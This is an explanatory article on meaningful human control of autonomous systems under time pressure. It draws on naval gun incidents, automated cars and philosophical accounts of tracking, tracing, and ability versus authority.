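# Meaningful human control of AI systems under time pressure: ability, authority and shared control

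## What is meaningful human control, and why does speed matter?

Meaningful human control over an autonomous system is control good enough to guide what the system does and to justify holding people responsible for the result. The phrase comes from the debate over weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, and philosophers, lawyers and engineers have since applied it to cars, medicine and software. Control is only nominal when the person in charge has it on paper but lacks the time, understanding or means to change the outcome. A lack of time is hard to fix because many of these systems exist to act sooner than a person could.

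### The Phalanx gun

On 30 January 2024 a Houthi anti-ship missile got within a nautical mile of the American destroyer USS Gravely, according to Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). The ship shot it down with its Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that serves as a warship's last layer of defence. Tollast (2024) calculated in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* that a missile of this type, flying at about 300 metres per second, could have been five seconds from the hull at a distance of 1.6 kilometres.

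The Phalanx can do the whole job alone, from search and detection through tracking and firing to checking whether the target is destroyed, according to the U.S. Navy's official fact file, *MK 15* (2021). It fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute, or 75 a second, so nobody approves each shot. Military Times does not report whether the Gravely's crew had the gun in automatic mode that day. If they did, they controlled it in the sense that they had switched it on, knew roughly what it would shoot at, and could switch it off again. But in the last five seconds they could hardly have examined this particular radar contact and decided whether it was a missile.

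The attack on the frigate USS Stark shows why the choice of mode matters. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the ship, killing 37 sailors. The captain said in the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* that the crew normally kept the Phalanx gun in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. Defence and industry sources told the newspaper for *Stark’s Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* that the gun does not open fire in manual. According to the timeline in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, the crew put the gun in standby at about 21:08 and the first missile hit at 21:09.

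On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx gun set to engage automatically. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* recounts what followed. The crew of a British destroyer saw smoke ashore and warned the other ships of a probable missile, but the smoke came from an oil well that Iraqi troops had dynamited. The battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of material that confuses radar. The Jarrett's gun locked on to the chaff, fired, and hit the Missouri with 20-millimetre rounds. People had raised the false alarm, but the gun then fired at the wrong target, a danger the Stark's captain had worried about less than four years earlier.

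Neither case clearly shows that people fail because events move too fast. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*, the Navy's formal investigation of the Stark blamed serious command deficiencies and found that the crew could have defended the ship if they had used its combat system properly.

### Where the phrase came from

Article 36, a British organisation that works on law and policy to limit harm from weapons, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" to prominence with its paper *Killer Robots* in April 2013. The paper compared two official British positions. A minister, Lord Astor, had just told the House of Lords that weapon systems would always be under human control. The Ministry of Defence had written in a 2011 doctrine note that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without recourse to a human, would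 be only a small technical step, and that this could be entirely legal if the system assessed the legal principles properly.

"Human control" by itself, then, rules out very little. Some human always sets some parameters of a mission, and Article 36 held that this is clearly not enough. Hence the adjective, and a list of minimum requirements:

- **Information.** The operator and the planners need adequate knowledge of the target area, of why the system has proposed a given object as a target, of the mission's aims, and of the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects.
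- **Action.** A human operator has to start the attack by a positive act.
- **Accountability.** Those who assess the information and carry out the attack have to answer for the outcome.

Control also has to apply to *individual attacks*. Article 36 conceded that one attack may include several target objects, but control stops being meaningful once a system makes multiple attacks that each require timely thought about target, context and effects.

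Article 36 cited the Phalanx gun in a footnote as an existing weapon that attacks on preset indicators. Defenders of such weapons argue that their use is lawful because the operator understands how the sensor works and controls where and for how long it runs. Article 36 objected that British doctrine never specified how tight those limits must be. Its own list is also hard to apply to the Phalanx. A crew that turns on automatic mode has performed a positive act. Whether that act starts *the attack* depends on whether turning the mode on covers a single engagement or everything the gun does for the rest of the watch, and the 2013 paper gives no rule for deciding which.

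Amoroso and Tamburrini note in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that earlier documents had referred to human control, but they credit Article 36 with putting it at the centre of the discussion. Many states welcomed the formula, including in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons for its appeal. Unlike a ban, a demand for control leaves room for some autonomous functions. Diplomats and the public can understand it without technical training. It also let governments avoid the old dispute over where automation ends and autonomy begins.

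Because the phrase was so broad, people stopped specifying what was to be controlled as its use spread. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, identified this as a source of misunderstanding, since the phrase could mean control over weapon systems, their critical functions or individual attacks. The difference is large under time pressure, when a crew can have excellent control over the Phalanx as equipment but none over a particular burst. Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* calls the notion a loaded political concept, which seems fair as a description of its origins, but that doesn't mean it can't be made precise.

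### Responsibility gaps, and the spread beyond weapons

People call for meaningful human control partly because they worry about responsibility gaps, which are harms for which no person can fairly be held responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, connect these gaps to the legal conditions for liability. Some forms of liability require only a fairly simple causal link between the person and the event. Criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. An operator with five seconds to act may lack the opportunity even if the other conditions are met, and convicting them would then be unfair.

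Putting a person somewhere in the process is not enough for meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven observe that someone can be able to influence part of a system but not the morally important part, or can have a task that amounts to pressing a button by reflex when a light comes on. Their theory requires that the system respond to the relevant human reasons and facts (tracking) and that its results be traceable to at least one person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it (tracing).

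The Stark case shows how much meaningful human control depends on time. The captain told reporters he was not sure whether he was to blame. The Navy's finding against the command is fair if his crew had enough time to arm the gun. Otherwise, it blames people for a failure they had no real chance to prevent.

All of this applies beyond weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend their account to self-driving cars, citing the driver who died in 2016 when his car, in autonomous mode, mistook a large white truck for sky. The handbook that Abbink and colleagues introduce covers automated driving, recommender and decision-support systems, and robots in medicine and care, as well as military AI. They list three ways in which AI strains human control, starting with a mismatch in decision speed, followed by the opacity of the systems and the complexity of the organisations around them. They also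 warn against overrating human control, since machines can be faster and more accurate than people and self-driving cars don't drive drunk.

### Systems, loops and levels

Cook reports in *Taming Killer Robots* that an autonomous system is generally understood as one that can carry out complex tasks in a wide range of circumstances without direct human involvement. But Schraagen (2024) argues in *Bounded Autonomy* that no system has autonomy without qualification, just as no person has unbounded rationality.

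Control is a loop of perceiving the situation, choosing what to do, acting, and then perceiving the result and correcting. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, trace the idea to cybernetics, the science of feedback that Norbert Wiener introduced in 1948, and illustrate it with wooden throwing spears some 300,000 years old. The bearer has to control when the spear flies and what it hits. Even with a weapon this simple, control depends partly on time, because the spear becomes uncontrolled once nobody can influence it strongly enough before it takes effect.

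The usual terms describe the human's position relative to this loop. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, defines them clearly (CNAS, 2015). With a human *in the loop*, the machine takes some action, then waits for a person to act before it continues. With a human *on the loop*, the machine does not wait, but a person can step in and stop it. With the human *out of the loop*, the machine acts and the person cannot intervene. An operator watching a Phalanx in automatic mode is on the loop.

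More than a decade later, the definition has barely changed. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, an article on the US Department of Defense, cites a definition of on-the-loop weapons as robots that select targets and deliver force under an operator who can override them. Neither this definition nor the think tank's states how long the operator must have to intervene, so a weapon keeps its on-the-loop label even when the window for an override shrinks to nothing. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, goes further, arguing that under realistic conditions, compressed decision windows and the mismatch between machine and human speed turn supervision into rubber-stamping. This is an advocacy group's summary, and "realistic conditions" vary a good deal, but the conclusion follows without further evidence where the window is shorter than the operator's reaction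 time.

Engineers also grade automation by level. The best-known scale, from the engineering body SAE, runs from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full driving automation). The most important boundary for control is between levels 2 and 3. At level 2, the car steers and brakes, but the driver must pay full attention throughout. At level 3, the car drives itself under set conditions, and the driver must take over when prompted. Flemisch and colleagues describe an "unsafe valley" between the two levels.

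### What makes a setting high-tempo

A setting is high-tempo when the time available for a decision (*A*) is close to or less than the time a person needs to perceive, choose and act (*N*).

The threshold has no fixed value in seconds because *N* depends on the task. Five seconds is plenty for braking behind a car whose brake lights have come on, but very little for judging whether a radar contact is a missile or a friendly aircraft. Tempo therefore depends on both the situation and the person's job, so a designer can sometimes lower it by making the job easier. Devitt (2023) adds that autonomous systems may also work at tempos far slower than human thought, and that moral and legal responsibility is hard to secure at either extreme.

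The pressure has three sources, and they call for different remedies.

**Fast events** directly reduce *A*. CBS News' *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission* reports that destroyer crews in the Red Sea often had only seconds to decide whether to engage and with which weapon. Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain, told Military Times that a low-flying missile may go undetected until it is well inside the range of the longer-range interceptors, which uses up time before anyone knows there is a decision to make.

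**Many simultaneous decisions** can overwhelm a person even when there is ample time for each one. An operator who needs twenty seconds per contact can handle at most three a minute. If four arrive every minute, the operator falls another twenty seconds behind each minute, and soon the later contacts get no attention at all. Van Tol raised this kind of concern about the Red Sea, where the crews had done very well, but mostly against one or two targets at a time. It remained to be seen how they would cope with coordinated salvos.

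An opponent who gains from delay creates time pressure even when the underlying events are slow. Scharre (2018) quotes Frank Kendall, then a senior Pentagon official, who said in 2016 that others would automate with fewer constraints and that the United States would be at a fundamental disadvantage if it did not. The other side can reason the same way. Enemark's *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, submitted to the British Parliament, describes the resulting fear that conflicts will become more likely to escalate quickly if AI pushes attack and defence beyond the tempo that humans can comprehend. Rivals could in principle agree to relieve this pressure because it comes from their own choices, unlike the time limit set by a missile already in flight.

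Automated trading combines all three: bots decide faster than any human, their owners can copy them without limit, and a trader who stops to think loses the price to a faster one. Flemisch and colleagues report that bots made about three-quarters of trades on US stock markets in 2018. On 6 May 2010, trading bots, together with other factors, caused a "flash crash".

### The same speed that justifies the machine

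The US Navy uses close-in weapons because they respond automatically, faster than people can react, according to Kunstmann's *Close-in Weapons Systems* (2025). The *Ethical Autonomy Working Paper* (2015) counted at least 30 countries that had defences with human-supervised autonomous modes, for attacks that come with too little warning for people to respond in time.

The central difficulty is that people hand over the task because the machine is faster than they are, and the same difference in speed removes their chance to catch its mistakes. An operator with enough time to review each engagement would hardly need automatic mode. Requiring review anyway risks failing to stop an attack, as happened on the Stark, while dispensing with it risks firing at the wrong target, as the Jarrett's system did.

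People who study these weapons draw opposite lessons about human control. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode (2021) presents a study with Tom Watts of 28 air defence systems. It concludes that decades of automation have gradually diminished meaningful human control in specific uses of force, and that this practice sets a bad precedent for what counts as control. A contributor to War on the Rocks, a defence publication, argues that a human in the loop can make things worse when a weapon is built to engage at superhuman speed, such as a ship's self-defence system, and that control is sometimes an illusion that distracts from better safeguards. Both accept that the operator may not control the single engagement, but they disagree about whether to restore that control or design around its absence. The answer depends partly on how much control people can exercise elsewhere, for instance when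 a designer fixes what the weapon may treat as a target or a commander decides where to switch it on.

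## What separates meaningful control from nominal control?

People have answered this question in two main ways. Operational answers list what the person in charge needs, such as information, training and time. Philosophers start from when it is fair to hold someone responsible, then work out what the whole system, including its designers and rules, would have to be like. The lists are easier to check, but most concentrate on the operator, who may have the least chance to change what happens once a fast system is running.

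Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, describe an automated car that makes a good test case. It steers, adjusts its speed, responds to other road users and can normally complete a whole trip without help. The driver may take their hands off the wheel but has to stay alert and take over whenever the car signals with a visual alert and a loud sound. The car has no system for checking whether the driver is paying attention. The manufacturer's advertising emphasises how much the car can do by itself.

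Suppose a lorry is crossing the road ahead, and the car's software recognises it so late that the alarm sounds one second before impact. The driver has a steering wheel, a brake pedal and full authority to use them. Is the car under meaningful human control?

### What the operator needs

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre drew up one of the best-known lists in a 2015 primer on weapons. It has three elements:

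- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
- Designers have built and tested the weapon, and operators have trained on it, so that people can control it effectively.

Time is missing from this list, although a conscious decision takes time. Boardman and Butcher made it explicit in a 2019 NATO paper, stating that people must be able to make an informed choice early enough to influence what the system does. A choice therefore falls short if it is uninformed, comes too late, or has no effect.

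Other lists from the weapons debate overlap with these. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) summarises a 2016 briefing by Roff and Moyes, who wanted predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human action with the potential to intervene, and some standard of accountability. Amoroso and Tamburrini start instead from the human's roles, which are to catch failures, answer for the outcome, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decision.

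Any of these lists is enough to show that the driver's control of the car is nominal. With one second left, the driver's choice comes too late, and it is probably also uninformed, because a driver who has stopped watching first has to work out what the alarm is about.

What follows from that is less clear, because none of the lists puts a number on "timely" or "enough", and somebody else may have had some control even if the driver had no real control. Calvert similarly criticises Kwik's 2022 framework for weapons for centring on the operator, although many other people can influence what the weapon does. An engineer decided when the car's alarm would sound, so it would be odd to conclude that the crash was outside human control just because the driver couldn't react.

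### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build their account on an old dispute about free will. Human actions have causes in the brain, upbringing and circumstances. Compatibilists hold that people can still be responsible for what they do, whatever caused it, as long as they have the right kind of control over it. They disagree with some philosophers who think people are responsible only if they have a special power to escape those causes, and with others who think nobody is ever responsible.

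A compatibilist can judge responsibility for a machine's decision by how the machine fits into a person's way of deciding. If responsibility required a special human power, handing any decision to a machine would make responsibility for it disappear.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a 1998 theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who call the right kind of control *guidance control*. Its two conditions both concern the process that leads to the action.

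The process has to be moderately responsive to reasons, meaning that in a broad enough range of circumstances it would recognise a strong reason to act differently and produce a different action. For example, an agoraphobic who sees somebody in the street in need of rescue accepts that he ought to help, but his phobia makes it extremely hard for him to act on that reason, even though going outside would not be dangerous. Drugs, brain lesions and coercive threats can excuse people in the same way.

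The process also has to be the person's own. People make it their own by believing, on decent evidence, that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for those choices. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has knowingly adopted a random process and is still responsible for the result. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond well to reasons, but the process belongs to whoever did the brainwashing.

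Fischer and Ravizza judge control by how the process that actually led to an action is disposed to work, without requiring that the person could have brought about a different outcome at the time. This is useful for fast machines, because a lack of alternatives in the last few seconds does not by itself show that nobody had control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that when people decide partly through a device, the process can include the device, its interfaces and the other people involved. They develop responsiveness to reasons into "tracking" and ownership into "tracing".

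### Tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge to explain what responsiveness means for a machine. In their example, a tennis fan leaves a Wimbledon final just before the end. Rain stops play, and the broadcaster shows last year's final between the same two players. The fan comes back, sees Federer serving for the match, and switches off, believing that Federer has won. Play later resumes and Federer does win. The fan's belief is true and reasonable, but it isn't knowledge, because he would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

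Nozick's remedy is to require that the belief would change with the facts. For a weapon that has to detect whether children are near a target, this gives two conditions:

- If children were present, the system would register them.
- If no children were present, the system would not register any.

Correct results are therefore not enough for meaningful control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that appeared to distinguish wolves from huskies very well, but did so by detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf, so its good results depended on which photographs it happened to be given.

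Besides knowledge, tracking requires that the system's behaviour vary with the relevant human reasons, so that it would act differently if the people behind it had different reasons. A weapon with perfect sensors fails to track these reasons if it continues an attack after its commander has good reason to call it off.

The car fails on both counts. Its software detects the lorry too late to act on the driver's wish to arrive alive. The car also fails earlier if the driver stopped watching ten minutes ago, because it cannot detect this and keeps going at full speed even though its safety depends on the driver watching. A car that monitored the driver could slow down and stop at the roadside.

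Tracking can be improved by changing a system's surroundings as well as its sensors. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest, for instance, separate lanes for automated vehicles, so that a car that can't deal safely with cyclists never encounters one. They also accept that no system responds perfectly and that someone has to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose, but they don't say how.

### Tracing

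Tracing starts from a familiar idea about blame. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of the crash, but is still responsible for it because of the earlier decision to drink and drive. If somebody secretly drugged the driver's tea, that person is responsible.

An autonomous system's actions can be traced to many people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that at least one person involved in the system's design or use understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may fairly hold them to account for what it does.

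An organisation could meet each condition in a different person and still have a responsibility gap. Programmers may know a weapon's limits very well but assume that commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders may accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. The gap exists even though nobody has bad intentions and the two groups together have all the necessary knowledge.

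The same thing can happen with the car. The engineers know that it sometimes recognises lorries late, but they consider it the driver's job to deal with this. The driver accepts that job and has also seen the advertisements. A clause in the sales contract that makes the driver responsible would not help, because it would not improve the driver's understanding of the car.

Understanding a system can be difficult even for professionals. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to weigh before deploying an autonomous weapon. The factors include its accuracy and explosive power, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether the staff could switch it off immediately, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software.

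The wording of the tracing condition seems too generous, because a manager who never opens the technical reports on their desk is still "in a position to understand" the system. That may be enough to blame the manager afterwards, but it doesn't make the system safer, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that tracing is also about having people who are able and motivated to prevent harm.

### A button without control, and control without a button

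Control can be nominal even when nothing fires without a human act. For example, an operator might have two seconds to approve each engagement and press a button whenever a light comes on. If the light came on for an airliner, the operator would still press the button, so the operator's reasons for not shooting at airliners make no difference to what happens. A well-designed light could still reflect the reasons of the engineers who built it, but this one doesn't distinguish airliners from missiles, so the system fails to track anyone's relevant reasons. If the operator has never learned what triggers the light, and the engineers count on the operator to catch mistakes, tracing fails as well.

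Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the opposite case, collision-avoidance systems that make airliners swerve when they come dangerously close. The default policy in a split-second emergency is to defer to the system, though the pilot can override it. Nobody needs to choose the aircraft's direction while it swerves, but the manoeuvre responds to the positions of both aircraft and serves a purpose that pilots, passengers and regulators share. If the engineers and pilots also understand the system and accept that they are responsible for it, both conditions hold.

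Much of the pilot's responsibility in this case concerns what they do before take-off. Van den Hoven has argued that pilots have a duty to check in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who could have checked but didn't, and then ends up locked into a collision, is responsible because of that earlier failure. But no pilot can check everything, so pilots have to rely on inspectors, mechanics and designers. If one of those people did their job badly, the responsibility may be theirs. Designers also have a duty to build systems whose behaviour pilots can examine.

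So taking part in every action does not guarantee that a person has meaningful control. A person can also have such control without taking part in the action at all, though this is controversial. Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, hold that a human operator must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject this as a general rule, although they agree that the weapons of 2018 were not good enough to attack by themselves in unstructured surroundings.

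### Which reasons come first?

Tracking is complicated because people often have several reasons at once. A driver may intend to turn right, plan to get home and want to get there alive. Other people have reasons too, some of which end up in traffic law. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange these reasons on a "proximity scale". *Proximal* reasons, such as the intention to brake now, are at the near end, and tend to be simpler and closer in time to what the system does. *Distal* reasons, such as the plan to drive home, are further away, and the norms and values of a society are further still.

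They also sketch a rule for cars, which Kozlovski (2025) sets out in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*. The car responds to a proximal reason only if that reason doesn't conflict with a more distal one, and it follows the most proximal of the reasons that pass this test. In their example, Lucy is on her way home and wants to drive manually, so the car gives her control. A few minutes later its sensors detect an obstruction, and Lucy isn't slowing down. Her wish to drive now conflicts with safety, so the car takes control back.

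This rule puts safety ahead of the driver's freedom, and a different society might prefer another rule. The scale is useful even without it. A car from the 1970s follows its driver's proximal reasons almost perfectly, since it turns when the driver turns the wheel. The automated car also follows them, since it takes over the steering when the driver lets go of the wheel, as the driver intended. But it fails to follow the driver's more distal plan to reach the destination alive. If the driver isn't watching, more chances to intervene would not fix that failure, but more automation might.

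### Four properties to design for

An engineer cannot learn what to build from the definition of tracking. To address this, Cavalcante Siebert's group, which included engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers, asked which features of a system would bring about tracking and tracing. They proposed four properties, based on discussion rather than experiments, and illustrated them with the automated car and AI used in hiring.

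A system should have an explicit *moral operational design domain*. Car engineers use "operational design domain" to mean the conditions in which a car can drive itself, such as certain roads and weather. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the conditions in which it *ought* to. The relevant moral reasons might include avoiding accidents, saving time and giving older people more independence, and these can conflict. Technical limits are fairly easy to enforce, for example by geofencing, which keeps a vehicle inside a set area. Moral limits are harder to enforce, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect them to stay blurred, so people have to decide when the system may leave its domain or whether to use it at all.

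People and machines also need compatible representations of the task and of each other. A dangerous mismatch occurs when the driver assumes the car is in charge, while the car's software is designed on the assumption that the driver is. The example car is prone to this mismatch because its advertising encourages the driver to rely on it, while its software depends on the driver's attention without ever measuring it.

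For control to be meaningful, the people responsible for a system need both the ability and the authority to control it. A driver who may take over from an automated car at any time has the authority, but if the alarm sounds only at the last second, the driver doesn't have the ability.

Finally, explicit links should connect what the machine does with what people decided. Anyone who makes a morally important decision should know at the time that they are responsible for it, even if a machine carries it out, and investigators should be able to trace any outcome back to the human decisions behind it. Suppose a manager at the car company left out driver monitoring to save money. If the system had this property, the manager would have known that they would answer for the decision, and the company would have a record of it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may be more demanding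 than the original tracing condition. That seems good, since it closes the loophole for the manager with the unopened reports.

### Whose reasons count?

Herman Veluwenkamp, who helped propose the four properties, points out an ambiguity in tracking. A *motivating* reason is the one a person acts on, while a *normative* reason is a good reason, whether or not the person is aware of it. A driver may be motivated by revenge to run over a neighbour's flower bed, but has no good reason to. Veluwenkamp argues that systems should track normative reasons, since a phobia or an addiction excuses people because it stops them from responding to good reasons, even though they still act on motives.

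His reading changes some verdicts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the law and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. They hold that the commander is clearly guilty and that the weapon is under meaningful human control, because it does what the commander wants. If only good reasons count, the weapon fails the tracking condition, and it is awkward to explain why the commander is to blame for something that was not under meaningful control.

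Kozlovski gives a more everyday objection. A gambling addict tells the car to drive to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. This is a terrible decision, but should the car refuse? The best reply uses the moral operational design domain. Its designers can decide that the car will not evaluate where passengers want to go and will never drive over lawns except in an emergency. Good reasons then govern how the car drives, while the passenger still chooses the destination.

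Tracking faces a deeper problem under moral theories on which everyone has the same reasons. For a classical utilitarian, the fact that braking would save a life is a reason for the driver, the engineer and the regulator alike. Even if the car responds perfectly to that reason, this won't show which of them was responsible for what it did. It seems best to accept this limit and use tracing to determine who is responsible, and tracking only to establish that the system responds to the right reasons and facts.

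### Is tracking really control?

Giving tracking a smaller role raises another objection. Kozlovski notes that tracking can be understood as a form of the alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals and values people want it to. But a system can do what people want without being under their control. If a chauffeur always drives to the beach, and you happen to want to go there every day, you'll be satisfied even though you aren't controlling the car.

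The chauffeur would fail the tracking condition, however, because he would drive to the beach even if you wanted to go to work. Tracking requires that the behaviour would change if the reasons did, so a coincidental match is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also present tracking as only one necessary condition for meaningful control, alongside tracing.

This reply works, but it leaves out time. Suppose a weapon responds to a change in its commander's reasons only after an hour, once engineers have installed new software. It responds to human reasons over a day but not during an attack. Whether that is good enough depends on how quickly the reasons can change. For a gun that fires only at incoming missiles over open sea, an hour may be acceptable. For a weapon that searches a town for targets, where a school bus can turn the corner at any moment, it clearly isn't. The tracking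 condition ought to specify how quickly a system must respond, based on how quickly the morally relevant facts and reasons can change.

### When reasons don't settle the matter

Even if everyone agreed on whose reasons count, those reasons might not support one best action. Kozlovski calls this *reasons underdetermination*, where no option is better than the others but they aren't equally good either. The classic example, from Joseph Raz, is a choice between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. If the two were equally good, a slightly higher salary for lawyers should settle the choice, but for most people it wouldn't.

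Kozlovski thinks none of the proposals about tracking deals with such cases. Good reasons often fail to settle the choice. A moral operational design domain removes some options but can leave several. The proximity scale looks more promising because a system could compare the values it assigns to different reasons, but if these values are numbers, somebody has to invent a common unit for things that may not have one. Kozlovski imagines software that calculates the ideal response to a mutiny, weighing justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation, and finds the idea absurd.

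The scale could rank reasons from specific to general without using numbers, which would avoid the invented unit. But the ranking still couldn't put the safety of the car's passenger above or below the safety of a cyclist, because the two reasons are equally general.

Tracing also becomes harder. Suppose an AI system recommends giving an organ to patient A, and the doctor has to explain why patient B did not get it. "A is younger" isn't an adequate answer if several other factors favoured B and the balance of reasons didn't settle the choice. Kozlovski adds that a doctor in this position may see no grounds for contesting the recommendation and accept it.

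One proposal in the literature is that AI should make no recommendation in such cases and leave the choice to a person. This could make the system much less useful if the cases are common, and it fails when the person has only one second to decide. A better starting point is the philosopher Ruth Chang's argument that when reasons don't settle a choice, people can commit themselves to an option and thereby create a new reason for it. Regulators or designers could do this in advance, for example by committing to a rule that the car does not shift risk from its passengers to cyclists. The car could track that commitment, and responsibility would trace to the people who made it. Kozlovski leaves it to future research whether such commitments fit the framework. They wouldn't cover cases that nobody foresaw, but they would at least leave an arbitrary choice to people who had time to think about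 it.

### From concept to checklist

Calvert has made the broadest recent attempt to turn all this into guidance for designers. The preprint reviews work on defence, automated driving and healthcare, together with five related concepts chosen with the help of six experts, and distils it into nine principles. Two of them are tracking and tracing. The others tell designers to:

- distinguish people close to the system's operation from those further away, such as regulators;
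- consider the whole system, including its organisations and rules;
- use the concept both to design new systems and to evaluate existing ones;
- keep improving the system and its users after deployment;
- involve a broad range of stakeholders;
- make clear who does what when people and machines control something jointly;
- build in redundancy, so that one failure does not cause a catastrophe.

Calvert added redundancy to the original theory. In the car, it could mean a remote supervisor, or a second system that brakes if the first one misses something.

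The framework that goes with the principles has three layers. The innermost contains the machine, its user and any remote supervisor. The middle layer contains the designers, the people who train users, and the immediate surroundings. The outermost contains government, regulators and society. Control can improve as users and some machines learn from experience, or when people in the outer layers make deliberate changes, such as a software update, a training course or a new law. After the crash with the lorry, the manufacturer might change the alarm and a regulator might require driver monitoring. These changes would help future drivers, but they could not have been made in the one second the driver had before the crash.

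Calvert claims to have addressed the often-cited lack of clarity about how to apply meaningful human control, and this is partly true. A design team that followed the framework would have to name everyone who influences the car, ask what each person knows and can do, and look for missing safeguards. The team would probably notice that nothing monitors the driver.

A team using the framework must make the harder choices itself. Calvert considers the details of joint control too specific to each application for general rules, and leaves the technical design that would make an AI system follow human reasons outside the paper's scope. Someone still has to define those reasons and check that the system responds to them. Earlier work by Calvert and others produced a score for how well an automated driving system meets the tracing condition, but such measures are specific to their domain. There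 is no general threshold for how responsive a system must be or how well someone has to understand it. The car's designers also can't learn from the nine principles whether the alarm should sound two or ten seconds before the driver has to act.

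## How does the ability to control differ from the authority to control?

The driver with one second's warning of the lorry has the authority to brake but not the ability to brake in time. Authority and ability diverge in fast systems because a person still has permission to act when the time to do so has run out.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues based their requirement for both ability and authority on a framework that Frank Flemisch's research group published in 2012. The group worked on highly automated cars and wanted to let designers check, before anyone drove one, whether the driver's role made sense.

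### Four concepts

- **Control** means influencing a situation enough that it develops, or stays, the way the controller is aiming for.
- **Ability** is having the means and skill to perceive what is happening, choose a suitable action and carry it out. It includes resources such as tools, staff and time.
- **Authority** is what a person or machine may do. The system's designer usually settles this beforehand.
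- **Responsibility** is a duty that somebody has in advance, and also the judgement afterwards about who has to answer for the result.

If ability includes having enough time to act, it depends on the situation as well as the person. A racing driver with excellent brakes cannot avoid a crash if the hazard appears too late. Ability can therefore disappear within a second, even if nobody has done anything wrong.

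A person can have both the ability and the authority to control a system without controlling it, because they still have to act. A driver looking at a phone on an empty road is able and allowed to steer, but isn't steering. Feeling responsible can give people a reason to act, although what they feel responsible for may differ from what others later hold them responsible for.

Authority comes in two kinds. *Control authority* is permission to control something, such as the steering. *Control change authority* is permission to change who controls it. When two pilots fly an airliner, the one at the controls has control authority, and the captain has control change authority because he or she is allowed to take over at any time.

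The authority to control can determine what happens in an emergency. Suppose a car can brake within 0.2 seconds, but its designers only let it *propose* braking. It then has to wait for a driver who may need several times as long, so its faster reaction doesn't help.

### The rule and its reasons

Flemisch's group connected three of the concepts with a rule:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

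Authority shouldn't exceed ability because it is unwise to let someone do what they can't do properly. A parent doesn't let a small child decide when to cross a busy road, since the child can't judge the traffic. Responsibility shouldn't exceed authority because it is unfair to blame people for something they weren't permitted to influence. Together, these two rules imply that responsibility shouldn't exceed ability either, so it is also unfair to blame people for failing to do the impossible.

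Granting more authority than ability warrants is imprudent because it makes accidents more likely, while holding someone responsible for more than they had the authority to control is unfair to them after an accident.

The rule only sets upper limits. It doesn't require people to have as much authority as ability, although Flemisch's group noticed that people who think highly of their own ability tend to want matching authority. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt the rule but at one point write the reverse, that authority should not be smaller than ability. If both versions held, authority would have to equal ability. That seems too strict, since most passengers are able to grab the steering wheel but shouldn't be allowed to.

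### The diagram

The group also drew these quantities on a single scale, from fully manual control on the left to fully automatic control on the right. Each point in between is a division of the task, such as 20% driver and 80% machine.

A bar above the scale shows which divisions of control the human can handle, and a bar below it shows which ones the machine can handle. If the machine needs the driver to contribute at least 20%, its bar stops at the 80% mark. On a difficult road the driver's bar may also shrink, because the driver needs help from the machine.

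Small boxes mark the divisions that the designers permit. There are usually only a few, corresponding to the car's driving modes. The current mode has a solid border and the others have dashed borders. Arrows show control change authority, solid for a party that may change the mode and dashed for one that may only suggest a change.

Vertical lines show the actual division of control, the letter R marks where responsibility lies, and the letter C marks where control is *supposed* to lie, for instance according to the dashboard. Actual and supposed control can differ. For example, a driver may press a button to hand over the steering and assume the car now has it, although the car was unable to take over.

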